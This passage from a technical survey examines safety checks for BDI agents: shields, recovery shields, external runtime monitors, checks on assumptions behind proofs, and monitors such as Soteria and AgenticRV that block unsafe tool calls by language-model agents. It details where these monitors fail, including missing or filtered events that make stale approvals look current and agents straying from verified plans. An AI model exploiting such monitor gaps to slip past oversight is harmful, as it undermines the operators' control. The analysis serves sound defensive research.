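      +!location(robot,X) : location(robot,Y) & adjacent(Y,Z)
                            & not (X = Y) & not location(car,Z)
          <- !enter(Y,Z);
             !location(robot,X).
(P9)  +!enter(Y,Z) : true <- move(Y,Z).
(N1)  +location(car,X) : true <- true.
(N2)  -location(car,X) : true <- true.
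```

S_E must select reports about cars before goals. If it selects `+!enter(a,b)` while a report of a car in b is still waiting in C_E, the shield's trace doesn't contain that report yet, even though the agent already believes the car is there. The agent must also execute P9 in the same cycle as it adopts it, which the earlier repair to S_I ensures.

With that repair, the programmer could get the same protection by giving P9 the context `not location(car,Z)`, which reads the belief base directly. The shield is more useful when the rule depends on earlier events, or when the agent should wait and then continue the same plan.

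The 2025 prototype checks every command in an annotated plan, including actions, so it doesn't need the extra subgoal. It runs each check as a goal before the command, which again leaves at least one cycle between them in which a car can arrive. A Python script inserts the checks before the program starts, so a plan received later through TellHow has no checks, even if it is annotated.

### When a suspended intention can resume

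In Ferrando and Cardoso's approach, an intention resumes when its trace is "once again compliant" with the safety property. Taken literally, this condition can never be met, because no later event can undo the violation of a safety property. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use the term *bad prefix* for a trace that already contains a violation. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues note that the usual monitor for linear temporal logic can't recover after it has reported a violation.

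Ferrando and Cardoso's first example works for a different reason. Its formula, □(+b → ○(+c)), requires c to be the next event after b. The agent adds b and is about to post the goal g, which would violate the formula, so the shield holds g back. Then c arrives from elsewhere, and the agent can post g. The shield kept g out of the trace until c arrived, so the trace never violated the formula.

"Compliant" should therefore mean that the trace *followed by the blocked step* is not a bad prefix. But RecSusI tests only the trace, which in this example is never a bad prefix, so in every cycle until c arrived, the agent would resume the intention, fail to post g, and suspend the intention again.

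The result also depends on how the monitor treats the end of a trace. Bauer and colleagues distinguish a strong "next", which is false if there is no next event yet, from a weak "next", which is true in that case. With the strong version, the shield would reject b itself because c has not followed yet. Even with the weak version, c has to be the next event. Any other event that enters the trace first permanently violates the formula, and such an event is likely now that the trace includes events from the whole agent.

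A programmer can avoid most of these problems by writing formulas that only the agent's own steps can violate. The next table compares two formulas for P3s:

- formula A, `G(not +location(car,b))`, forbids the report of a car;
- formula B, `G(+location(car,b) -> (not +!enter(a,b) W -location(car,b)))`, forbids entering b after such a report.

It assumes that the agent suspends the intention as soon as a shield rejects a goal, that RecSusI tests the blocked step under formula B, and that no other events occur. Under formula A, the agent uses a recovery shield, explained below.

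| Event | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| a car enters b | violated | not violated |
| P3s posts `!enter(a,b)` | the agent suspends P3s until the car leaves | the agent suspends P3s until the car leaves |
| the car leaves b | the agent resumes P3s | the agent resumes P3s |
| P3s posts `!enter(a,b)` again | the shield rejects it again, because the old violation is still in the trace | the robot moves to b |

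Formula A can also stop the robot in a dangerous place. P3s posts its own goal again, so its first shield stays active for the whole trip. If a car enters b after the robot has moved on to c, the agent can't post the next goal and suspends the trip, which leaves the robot standing in c.

Even with Formula B, the agent doesn't check P3's context again when it resumes the plan. If P4 has moved the robot out of a in the meantime, the agent may still order `move(a,b)`. A shield on an escape plan could also keep the robot in an occupied lane.

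### Recovery shields

The agent can't prevent the car's arrival, which violates Formula A. For such external violations, Ferrando and Cardoso add *recovery shields*, which the agent generates when it suspends an intention. A recovery shield is a tuple ⟨σ, S, ψ⟩, where σ is a trace that starts empty, S contains the suspended safety shields, and ψ is the condition for resuming.

To construct ψ, the agent finds the first event at which the old trace violated the formula. It then requires the opposite of that event and of every later one:

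```
gen(+b)  = ◇(-b)        gen(+!g) = ◇(-!g)
gen(-b)  = ◇(+b)        gen(-!g) = ◇(+!g)
```

If the violation was `+location(car,b)`, ψ is ◇(-location(car,b)), and the agent resumes once it learns that the car has left b. The agent also adds the events from the recovery shield's trace to the old safety shields, so that they cover what happened during the suspension.

This last step is why formula A fails in the table. The old trace was a bad prefix, and adding events to it can't change that. When the agent suspends P3s a second time, the trace contains both the car's arrival and its departure. The new ψ requires the opposite of both, so the robot has to wait for another car to arrive and leave. After that, the shield rejects the goal again.

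Ferrando and Cardoso say that ψ is designed to restore the property in the trace, but they omit the proofs for lack of space. Their second example is a counterexample. The formula requires the goal g immediately after b, but two outside events, +c and -d, occur before g. The agent resumes after -c and +d and then posts g. The full trace still has +c directly after b, so it violates the formula.

The condition ψ can also be too weak, because ◇(-location(car,b)) stays true once a car has left, even if another arrives before the agent reaches RecSusI. It can be too strong as well, because it covers every event after the violation. Suppose the agent starts work on an unrelated goal, `!report(battery)`, between the car's arrival and the suspension. Then ψ includes ◇(-!report(battery)), and in Jason the event -!report(battery) means that the report has failed. If the report succeeds, the robot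 may never resume. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that ψ may contain unnecessary conditions and that a suitable ψ may not exist.

A better condition would be that the agent has received no report of a car in b since the last report that b was clear. This is a formula of *past* linear temporal logic, which refers to events up to now. A monitor can re-evaluate the formula after each event, so it can become false when a car arrives and true again when the car leaves. Both prototypes already use the University of Lübeck's *LamaConv*, a library that supports this logic. The formula would still depend on the reports, and Ferrando and Cardoso assume that the agent observes every relevant event.

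### The dentist appointment

The 2025 paper gives a demonstration with three agents but reports no measurements. A human agent asks an assistant to book a dentist appointment for 15:00. One second later it tells the assistant that this time is blocked, and five seconds after that it withdraws the message. The shield on the booking plan uses the formula `globally(not +blocked(Time))`, which has the same form as formula A. The assistant suspends the plan, resumes it when the time is free again, and completes the booking.

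Under the printed rules, the shield would reject the plan's next goal after the plan resumed. The prototype checks every command, yet the demonstration finishes, so the prototype presumably resets the monitor, a step missing from the rules.

The suspension also comes too late to affect the appointment. The assistant sends the request to the dentist in the plan's first command, before it learns that the time is blocked. The dentist agent confirms the booking whether or not the assistant's plan is suspended, so the shield delays only the message "Booking successful!". If the human had never withdrawn the block, the dentist would still have had an appointment at 15:00. To prevent that, the assistant would have to check the time again just before sending the request, and its plan would need a step that cancels the appointment if the time becomes blocked later.

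## Adding monitors outside the reasoning cycle

Shields and the other checks described so far run inside the interpreter, so a fault in the interpreter or in the agent's beliefs can disable them. An *external monitor* runs outside the reasoning cycle. It can receive percepts, requested actions and messages, but not the contents of the intention set C_I or the event set C_E, so it can't identify the agent's goals, chosen plan or suspended intentions.

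In the unsafe trace, an external monitor could record the operator's request, the report of a car in b, and `move(a,b)`, in that order. From this record, it could detect that the agent ordered a move into a lane after learning of a car there, but not that the agent had also lost its intention to deliver the waste.

### Monitoring messages with RV4JaCa

Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, add a monitor to JaCaMo, a framework that combines Jason with tools for programming the agents' environment and organization. It handles each message in four steps:

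1. A Java class called the Sniffer observes the message.
2. A component in the agents' environment converts the message to a standard data format and sends it to the monitor as a web request.
3. The monitor compares the message with a property in Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes the permitted sequences of messages.
4. If the message doesn't fit, the component can add a belief about the violation to a separate Jason agent, which warns the agents involved.

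The example is a system that helps hospital staff assign patients to beds. An agent representing the operator sends questions to an assistant agent, which consults other agents that validate or optimize the plan. The first property requires an operator who has received a validation result to decide what to do with it before changing the subject. With shorter names, it is:

```
Main     = Question*
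Question = validate Answer
Answer   = (result Decision) \/ any_answer
Decision = decide Answer
```

The operator can allocate all the patients, only those with valid allocations, or none, or ask for an optimized plan. In a later version of the system, a user responded to a proposal for one patient by asking about another, and the chatbot asked the user to answer its question first.

Engelmann and colleagues define `\/` as the union of two sets of traces, and `any_answer` matches every answer from the assistant, including one with a result. Under that definition, the property allows an operator who has just received a result to request another validation without deciding anything. To prevent this, the monitor must always try the left alternative first, or `any_answer` must exclude results.

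The second property requires each agent to answer a question before any other message follows:

```
Main = {let ag1, ag2; question(ag1,ag2) answer(ag2,ag1)}*
```

The variables take their values from the question, so the property covers any pair of agents. However, it is too strict for this system. When the operator asks for a validation, the assistant must consult other agents before answering, and its first message to one of them violates the property even though every agent is behaving correctly. The monitor should apply the property to each pair of agents separately and ignore messages outside that pair.

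Each agent could make these checks itself, but Engelmann and colleagues prefer to keep them out of the agents' plans, which makes the code easier to maintain. They don't measure how quickly or how reliably the monitor detects violations.

For the lane robot, such a monitor could compare messages from different senders, whereas `socAcc` examines one message at a time. It could flag the operator's request to go to b if the camera had already reported a car there. It would miss the unsafe trace, in which the operator's request is the only message and the car arrives later.

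RV4JaCa also doesn't block the message. The warning has to pass through one reasoning cycle in the warning agent and then one in the robot. With cycles of 50 milliseconds, this takes about a tenth of a second even if both agents respond immediately, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A monitor can also check whether a proof still applies. Results from AJPF, the model checker that executes the agent's own interpreter, often depend on assumptions about the environment. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) that no one can confirm such assumptions until the environment is fixed, so a monitor has to check them after deployment.

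Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, generate both AJPF's environment and the run-time monitor from one description. The developer lists the agent's percepts and actions, then adds three kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Meaning | Example for the lane robot |
|---|---|---|
| when | one belief can hold only while another does, or does not | when robot believes `clear(b)` it does not believe `location(car,b)` |
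| before | one event must occur before another can | robot performs `move(a,b)` before believing `location(robot,b)` |
| cause | an action always produces a certain change in belief | the action `move(a,b)` causes robot to believe `location(robot,b)` |

A compiler turns the description into a *trace expression*, which defines the permitted sequences of events. A second translation produces a Java environment that gives AJPF only the permitted percepts. At run time, the monitor receives each percept that appears or disappears and each action the agent performs. After each event, it updates the expression to show which events may come next and reports any event the expression doesn't permit.

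Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a cruise-control agent and a simulated Mars rover:

| | AJPF without constraints | AJPF with constraints | Monitor's average time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | about 0.5 ms |
| Mars rover | ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s | about 0.68 ms |

The monitor's time per event did not rise as the run got longer, and its effect on memory use was small.

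One cruise-control test used an agent modified so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions. AJPF could verify that the car would eventually be safe or braking only under the assumption that drivers never do this. In the simulator, a driver who did could crash the car. The monitor reported the violation as soon as the driver accelerated unsafely, but it did not intervene.

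In the rover test, the mast was made to fail when the agent ordered it to open. The monitor reported this only when the agent gave its next command, to turn the wheels. The constraint has no deadline, so the monitor can't detect a missing percept until some other event arrives in its place. If the lane robot's wheels jammed during `move(a,b)` and the agent waited for the result, the monitor might never report the failure. To detect it, the monitor would need a time limit for each move.

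### Gaps between the proof and the monitor

Using one description for both verification and monitoring keeps the two consistent when a developer edits it, but any mistake in it affects both. Under one cruise-control constraint, the car can't reach the speed limit until the *driver* has accelerated, although the agent is meant to accelerate by itself. AJPF therefore never examines a run in which the agent reaches the limit without the driver's help. The monitor would report such a run as a violation, so a test drive could expose the mistake.

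A more serious gap arises when the monitor accepts behaviour that AJPF has not examined. The generated environment changes the percepts only when the agent acts or sleeps, but the trace expression allows them to change at any time. If a car arrives while the lane robot's agent is still reasoning, the monitor reports nothing, even though the proof doesn't cover that case. The code for "before" constraints, as printed, has a similar gap. It never lets both beliefs appear for the first time together, whereas the monitor accepts one immediately after the other. Ferrando and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the environment matches the trace expression.

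### Responding to a failed assumption

During testing, developers can correct the description and run AJPF again. Ferrando and colleagues suggest involving a person or switching to a failsafe system if the system is already deployed. Their earlier paper, *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), also suggests reasoning about whether the system is currently safe. In the case studies, however, the monitor only reports errors. A developer could return the report to the lane robot as a belief, as RV4JaCa does, and write a plan to handle it. If a move had not brought the robot to b, the plan could check the robot's position before ordering another move.

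An assumption can fail without creating danger. A driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time may violate an assumption without causing a crash. For the lane robot, the sensors might add `location(car,b)` a moment before they remove `clear(b)`, which would violate the "when" constraint in the table. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), a monitored robot met its safety requirement in more situations than its design assumptions covered. A robot that stopped after every violation would often stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous on a road.

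Better assumptions would make the reports more useful. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption under which the rest of a system satisfies a property, so that the monitor doesn't forbid more than necessary. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) divides assumptions that are hard to monitor as a whole into parts that separate monitors can check.

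The response should also depend on which assumption failed, so the monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) returns the set of violated assumptions. The lane robot can retry a failed move, but if its car sensor stops working, it should start no more moves and call for help. *Agents as Software* (2026) similarly recommends replanning after a recoverable violation and aborting or escalating after an unrecoverable one.

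### Inner and outer checks compared

| | Check inside the cycle | Monitor outside the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | beliefs, goals, plans and intentions | percepts, actions and messages, possibly from several agents |
| Finding a safe alternative | can choose another plan or add a goal | can report, block an action or trigger a fixed emergency response |
| Faults in the interpreter | may stop the check from working | need not affect a separate monitor with its own data |
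| Cost per cycle | ranges from one lookup to several extra cycles | under 1 ms per event in the two case studies, plus any wait for a reply |

Costantini builds monitors into the agent so that constraints can refer to its goals and plans. A check inside the reasoning cycle can redirect the agent before it commits to an unsafe plan. For example, the earlier check in `selectOption` let the agent wait instead of adopting the unguarded P5. If a monitor outside the cycle blocked the same move, the agent would learn only that an action had failed.

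An outer monitor is more useful when the agent's code is wrong. If a faulty plan deletes the camera's report of a car from the belief base, an outer monitor that receives the camera's reports directly can still block the move. It loses this advantage if it relies on the agent's belief base for information. RV4JaCa's monitor is only partly independent, because its warning passes through one Jason agent and the response depends on another.

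The outer monitor can also be faster than some inner checks. A car at 15 metres per second travels one centimetre in the 0.68 milliseconds the outer monitor takes. Each command inserted by the shield prototypes can take a full cycle, during which the car travels up to 75 centimetres. But if the car has to wait for a remote monitor's approval before acting, the network delay counts too, and another car may arrive in the meantime. The developer must also decide what happens if no reply comes; for a move into another lane, the safe default is to refuse. AJPF proofs add no run-time overhead, as Luckcuck and colleagues note, because the checking is done beforehand.

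The lane robot should have both kinds of check. The inner check would help the agent choose a safe plan. The outer check would be a small gate between `act` and the wheels that keeps its own record of cars and blocks any move into an occupied lane. One outer monitor may not be enough for every requirement. In a test with scripted sequences of actions, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) found that a monitor checking the order of events missed an error in a report, while a monitor reading the text caught it.

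The next table assumes that the gate also receives the robot's messages:

| Hazard | Inner check | Outer gate | Needed outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing plan | can add the goal of leaving the lane | can report that the robot has not moved in time | an emergency controller, if the agent has no working plan |
| stale context | `act` blocks the move | blocks the move | a controller that can react if a car arrives after the move starts |
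| stale belief | misses it | misses it if it uses the same sensors | a second, independent sensor |
| goal from outside | `socAcc` can refuse it | can compare it with other agents' messages | nothing further |
| plan from outside | `socAcc` can refuse it | can report the message and block unsafe moves | nothing further |
| lost intention | can detect that the robot holds waste but does not intend to deliver it | can detect only a missed deadline | nothing further |
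| fault in the interpreter | may fail too | blocks unsafe moves | an emergency controller, if the robot has to leave its lane |

More checks on the same data don't help with stale beliefs. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) note that monitors usually assume complete information, which faulty sensors can't provide, and they extend monitoring to cases where some information is missing. A gate that distinguishes "no car" from "no data" could stop the robot from moving without data, but it still couldn't detect a car that the sensor wrongly reported as absent.

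A second sensor could make unsafe moves rarer. With the earlier figures, in which a sensor misses one car in a hundred, about one move in 900 is unsafe. If the robot moves only when two such sensors both report a clear lane, and their errors are independent, the figure falls to about one in 90,000. Fog that affects both sensors would remove much of that benefit.

The wheels can also fail. Dennis explains that verifying the agent's decisions can show only that the agent will *try* to stop when it believes there is an obstacle, so engineers have to test the brakes and their controller separately.

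## Using generated plans and learned components

Every proof and check so far assumes that a programmer wrote the agent's plans and that someone could read them before the agent started. In many newer designs, a planner, learning algorithm or language model supplies some of the plans or beliefs, sometimes while the agent is running.

A new component's effect on a proof depends on what it replaces. A component that generates plans changes the plan library but not the transition rules. The earlier invariant K, for example, still holds if every new plan has its move as the first formula. A component that determines whether a plan's context holds replaces the function AppPlans, so any proof that relies on the rule Appl1 fails. A check in `act` still covers every action, whether a person or a program wrote the plan.

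### Which parts of the cycle are learned

In their 2025 survey, Agiollo and Omicini sorted 98 works by the part of a BDI agent that machine learning supplies. They included agents whose designers never used BDI terms, as long as the parts corresponded. Some works count in more than one row:

| Part of the agent | Works | What the learned component does |
|---|---|---|
| planning | 62 | generates plans (51 works), chooses between them or repairs them |
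| belief representation | 46 | stores, updates or extends the beliefs |
| belief revision | 7 | mostly turns sensor readings into beliefs, without resolving conflicts |
| intention filtering | 3 | discards unsuitable intentions |
| option generation | 0 | would propose what to pursue next |

Of the works, 50 use a language model, and 73 keep the learned model fixed once the agent is running. Agiollo and Omicini regard a fixed model as a weakness because the environment may change, but it helps verification because the model that runs is at least the one the developers tested.

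The survey doesn't count the works that address safety or verification, and none of its six research questions covers either. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that belief revision and goal generation have attracted little work because a learned model's output is hard to verify or correct. Even in planning, they found only a few works that generate plans in a rigorous symbolic form, which a model checker would need.

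### Plans synthesized from a formal model

Developers can derive such plans from a model of the environment. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that does this for AgentSpeak. ATL formulas express what a group of agents can achieve whatever the other agents do. For example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that the agents in A have a strategy that eventually makes φ true. The developer describes the environment and writes each goal as an ATL formula. The model checker MCMAS then looks for a strategy, and ATLantis writes it out as a plan.

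ATLantis repeats this for everything the agent might know or not know. In the test case, two agents have to meet at a treasure on a grid of four rows and three columns and mine it together. For each agent's location, the rows an agent considers possible can form any of 15 non-empty sets, and the columns any of 7. There are two agents to locate, so one agent needs (15 × 7)², or 11,025, plans for one goal. ATLantis generated them in just under five minutes. Counted the same way, the lane robot would need 37,665 plans for each goal, given its four possible positions, four lanes that may each hold a car and five possible places for the waste.

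The plans' contexts are mutually exclusive, so S_Ap never has to choose between them. The plans are ordinary AgentSpeak text that exists before the agent starts, so a developer can model check them like any others. Model checking is still necessary because a plan from ATLantis doesn't always guarantee that its goal is achieved.

The main reason is how ATLantis treats uncertainty. Suppose a car is approaching the robot in b, and another car is in either a or c, but the robot doesn't know which. The robot should move to c if the other car is in a, and to a if it is in c. Under the semantics Léveillé describes, the formula for escaping still holds, and either move counts as a valid strategy. The robot needs a *uniform* strategy, which in the usual sense prescribes the same action in all states the agent can't tell apart. Léveillé instead calls a strategy uniform when it is the only one, and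 turned off the search for uniform strategies in the test.

If MCMAS finds no strategy, ATLantis assigns definite values to the unknown facts and reuses a strategy found for those values. A robot that doesn't know whether b is occupied could therefore get a plan that assumes b is empty.

The generated plans also undo the earlier repair to S_I, because each one starts with `.drop_all_intentions`, so a move can no longer be the first formula. The command can also delete an intention to leave an occupied lane. In the treasure game, the agents choose a new plan after every perception and use only its first action, which limits how old a plan can get. But in the model, only the agents' actions change anything, so the developer would have to model the traffic as another agent.

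### Repairing plans when actions stop working

A plan can be correct when the agent starts and fail later because a wheel wears out or sand blocks a path. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, extend Gwendolen, the BDI language that AJPF can verify, so that an agent repairs such plans itself. The programmer describes each action by its preconditions, its expected effects and a failure threshold. The agent then works as follows:

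1. After each action, it records in a log of fixed length how its beliefs changed and whether the change matched the description.
2. When the failures of an action in the log reach the threshold, it replaces the expected effects with those that the failed attempts produced. If these differ, recent attempts count for more.
3. It asks a planner for a sequence of actions that has the original effects, given the new description.
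4. It puts this sequence in place of the action in all its plans.

Suppose a patrolling robot finds that `move(0,1)` now takes it to waypoint 3. After four failures, the agent changes the action's description, and the planner replaces the action with `move(0,1), move(3,1)`.

Stringer and colleagues tested this on a route through five waypoints, with ten runs for each setting. When each additional connection between waypoints had a 10% chance of being available, the agent found a patch in three of the ten runs. At 50% it found a patch in nine of ten, and at 60% and above it failed once in 50 runs. They did not test whether the patched plan still satisfied a safety property.

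For the lane robot, it might not. Suppose the adjacency facts run both ways and the wheels begin to slip, so that `move(a,b)` takes the robot all the way to c. The planner's patch is `move(a,b), move(c,b)`. P3's context checks only that b is clear, but the robot now drives into c first. The agent has learned the action's new effects but kept its old preconditions, so nothing requires c to be clear. The check in `act` doesn't help, because it takes the destination from the action's name and tests only b for a car. Every check that interprets an action has to use the new description.

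The method also can't yet handle actions with variables, so a programmer would have to split P3 into one plan for each pair of lanes. A patch can have side effects that prevent a later step of the same plan from working, because the planner accounts for only the failed action and not the rest of the plan.

The transition rules still apply after a repair, but a property that AJPF proved for the original plans may no longer hold. In the earlier position paper *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent must be verified again whenever its plans change, and leave possible exceptions to later research. Verifying one platooning agent took AJPF about 12 hours, so repeating verification after each change is realistic only for an agent with long idle periods.

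*Adaptive Cognitive Agents* also considers verifying all possible patches in advance. AJPF would treat each action in a plan as a sequence of up to *l* actions with unspecified effects, so a proof would cover every patch up to that length. However, the search would be very large, and programmers would have to add emergency plans for outcomes that can never occur.

The 2020 paper warns against learning from failure where failure is unsafe, and recommends a controlled stop instead. This applies to the lane robot, which, with a threshold of four, would drive into c unchecked four times before its agent changed the description.

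### Language models that write AgentSpeak plans

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let an AgentSpeak(L) agent request plans from a language model. The agent sends the model a goal along with its beliefs, existing plans and available actions, then parses the answer and adds the new plans to its library. The plans may refer to new beliefs and goals, but they can use only actions the agent already has.

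In their example, an agent on a grid has the goal of reaching home and no plan for it. A good answer from the language model would contain three plans. The agent does nothing if it is already home, moves towards home if it perceives home next to it, and otherwise moves in a random free direction and tries again. The third plan introduces a new goal, `?random_free_dir(Dir)`, so the agent requests a plan for that goal too.

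The agent can perform only the actions that the programmer provided, so a check in `act` that handles all of them also handles every generated plan. Nothing else about the plans is guaranteed. For example, P5, the plan that moves the robot without checking for cars, meets all the constraints that Ciatto and colleagues set.

When the agent asks for a plan can make this worse. Agents commonly ask when they have no suitable plan. For the lane robot, this happens when a car blocks the next lane and P3 isn't applicable, so the robot would ask for another way to move just when it ought to wait.

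A generated plan may also test a belief that the agent never acquires. For example, if no sensor or plan ever adds a belief about `blocked`, the condition `not blocked(Z)` in a plan's context always holds and provides no protection. Before accepting a generated plan, the agent should check that every belief in its context has a source, and that every move has the required guard and comes first in its plan. Both checks need only the text of the program.

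### Language models that judge contexts and translate messages

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) presents NatBDI, which changes the agent's reasoning cycle. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), developers write plans in restricted English, and a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from others decides whether the agent's beliefs support a plan's context. If there is no instruction for a situation, the agent uses a policy learned by trial and error, according to *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a proposal to reproduce the work. On tasks from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science exercises, Ichida and colleagues found that giving the agent written plans was more efficient than relying on machine learning alone.

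Here the language model now judges which plans belong in AppPlans, and it can be wrong. If it overlooks one *reported* car in a hundred, the rate of unsafe moves rises from the earlier one in 900 to about one in 450. The learned policy can also choose an action without any plan, so a proof about the plans doesn't cover that action.

The new test could be safer in one respect than AgentSpeak's `not`, which treats a lane as clear when the agent has no belief that a car is in it. If a sensor failure left the agent with no beliefs about lane b, a model that judges correctly would reject the plan, because "There is no car in lane b" doesn't follow from sentences that never mention lane b.

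ChatBDI translates what people say to an agent and leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando designed it for existing Jason programs (*Let Me Talk to You!*). A language model first classifies a sentence as information, a question or a request. ChatBDI then compares the sentence with the beliefs and triggers the agent already uses, and selects the closest. If nothing is close enough, it tells the user that it didn't understand. Otherwise the language model adapts the selected expression to the sentence, and the agent receives an ordinary message, such as a Tell or an Achieve. Gatti also uses ChatBDI for Jason agents with bodies in a three-dimensional virtual world (*Raise BDI Agents, First Steps*).

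The message rules of Vieira and colleagues still apply, so a proof that covers every message the agent could receive still holds. A proof that assumes the operator makes only sensible requests now also depends on the translation being correct, and Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that the translation can fail. The closeness test may miss the worst errors. For example, "Go to lane b" and "Stay out of lane b" are both close to `location(robot,b)`, and ChatBDI could turn either into the same Achieve message.

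ChatBDI also conflicts with two of the earlier precautions. It prepares each agent by sending it new plans in TellHow messages, which the lane robot should refuse. The developer can avoid the need for these messages by adding the plans to the program before verifying it. In the printed algorithm, ChatBDI's own agent sends the translated messages, so `socAcc` can't distinguish the operator from anyone else in the chat unless the implementation substitutes the speaker's name.

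### Verifying a language-model agent's plans with Soteria

In the designs above, apart from NatBDI's learned policy, a BDI interpreter still selects and executes each step. Many current agents have no such interpreter. Instead, a language model reads the task and the results so far and produces the next *tool call*, a request to another program such as a booking system. No transition rules like AgentSpeak's fix which tool call may come next, so there can be no induction over the rules like the proof of K. There is also no set C_I that records the agent's intentions. Developers can still check the plans the model writes and the calls it makes.

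He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, do both. A language model first turns a written policy and the descriptions of the tools into formulas, which a person corrects. For each task, the agent then writes a plan as a graph. The nodes are stages of the task, and each edge has a condition and usually a tool call. Before the agent makes any call, the program verifier Dafny checks that:

- every call satisfies the tool's preconditions;
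- the plan can't get stuck;
- every path through the plan obeys the policy.

In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but not whether any of the flights has already taken place. Dafny rejects the plan, and the agent can retry up to eight times. If every retry fails, the agent continues with the best partly verified plan.

The language model may also depart from a verified plan. A monitor therefore checks each call against the formulas and blocks any that violate them, much like a check in `act`. The agent can then consult the plan for another way to continue.

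He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. These are the results for the strongest of the four, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria and without violations | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline bookings | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| 114 retail orders | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| 43 tasks with files, documents and terminals | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

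With Soteria, there were no violations for any of the models, whereas the other safeguards tested kept at most 93% of the tasks free of violations. In the last row, the unguarded model completed more tasks than the model with Soteria if violations are ignored. An airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without, because the agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On the file tasks, Soteria more than halved the cost.

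The run-time monitor accounts for the absence of violations. In a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan led to 13 violations and a verified one to 10. Adding a library of verified sub-plans left 12, and adding the monitor left none. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 44% with the unverified plan to 46% with verification, 50% with the sub-plans and 60% with the monitor. The sub-plans also helped plans pass verification. The agent produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts with them, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

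The monitor enforces the same formulas that the test uses to define a violation, so the result shows that the blocking works but not that the formulas are right. Writing the formulas took a few hours for each set of tasks, and He and colleagues corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

One of the printed formulas has the same gap as P3. It allows a cancellation if a call at any earlier time confirmed that none of the flights had taken place, even if one has departed since that call.

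### Combining different monitors

AgenticRV, the system in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, can express such a limit and doesn't prescribe a language for the rules. It converts events from different agent frameworks into a common format, passes each monitor only the data it needs, and combines the monitors' verdicts into a decision to allow or block the call.

The test case is an agent that repairs a computer system after an incident. One monitor requires an approval within the last six steps and a backup within the last three before any repair, and blocks reports marked as secret. The other checks each report's text and destination. On scripted sequences with six unsafe and 28 safe requests, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together, they blocked all six unsafe requests and no safe ones.

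The monitors depend as much on the events they receive as on their rules. In a second test, an agent needed approval for each incident before reporting on it. When the events no longer identified the incident, approval for one incident allowed a report about another. The limits of six and three steps are also sensitive to missing events, because a monitor counts only the events it receives. If a developer filters out some events to save time, an old approval looks more recent.

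With the recovery shields, a monitor that recorded a blocked attempt as a violation could reject everything afterwards. AgenticRV also avoids this problem by distinguishing attempts from completed actions, so a monitor can check each new request against what has actually happened and still keep the attempt on record.

A guarded tool call took 0.3 milliseconds without monitors and 1.2 milliseconds with eight. These monitors returned an answer immediately, so monitors that run real checks would take longer.

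*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* proves that such a system prevents every unsafe action under four conditions. Every action must pass through a checkpoint, and the system must check and execute actions one at a time. A monitor must reject every unsafe request before it takes effect, and a rejection or a monitor failure must block the action. The proof doesn't cover the language model's reasoning or a car that arrives after the checkpoint has approved the lane robot's move.
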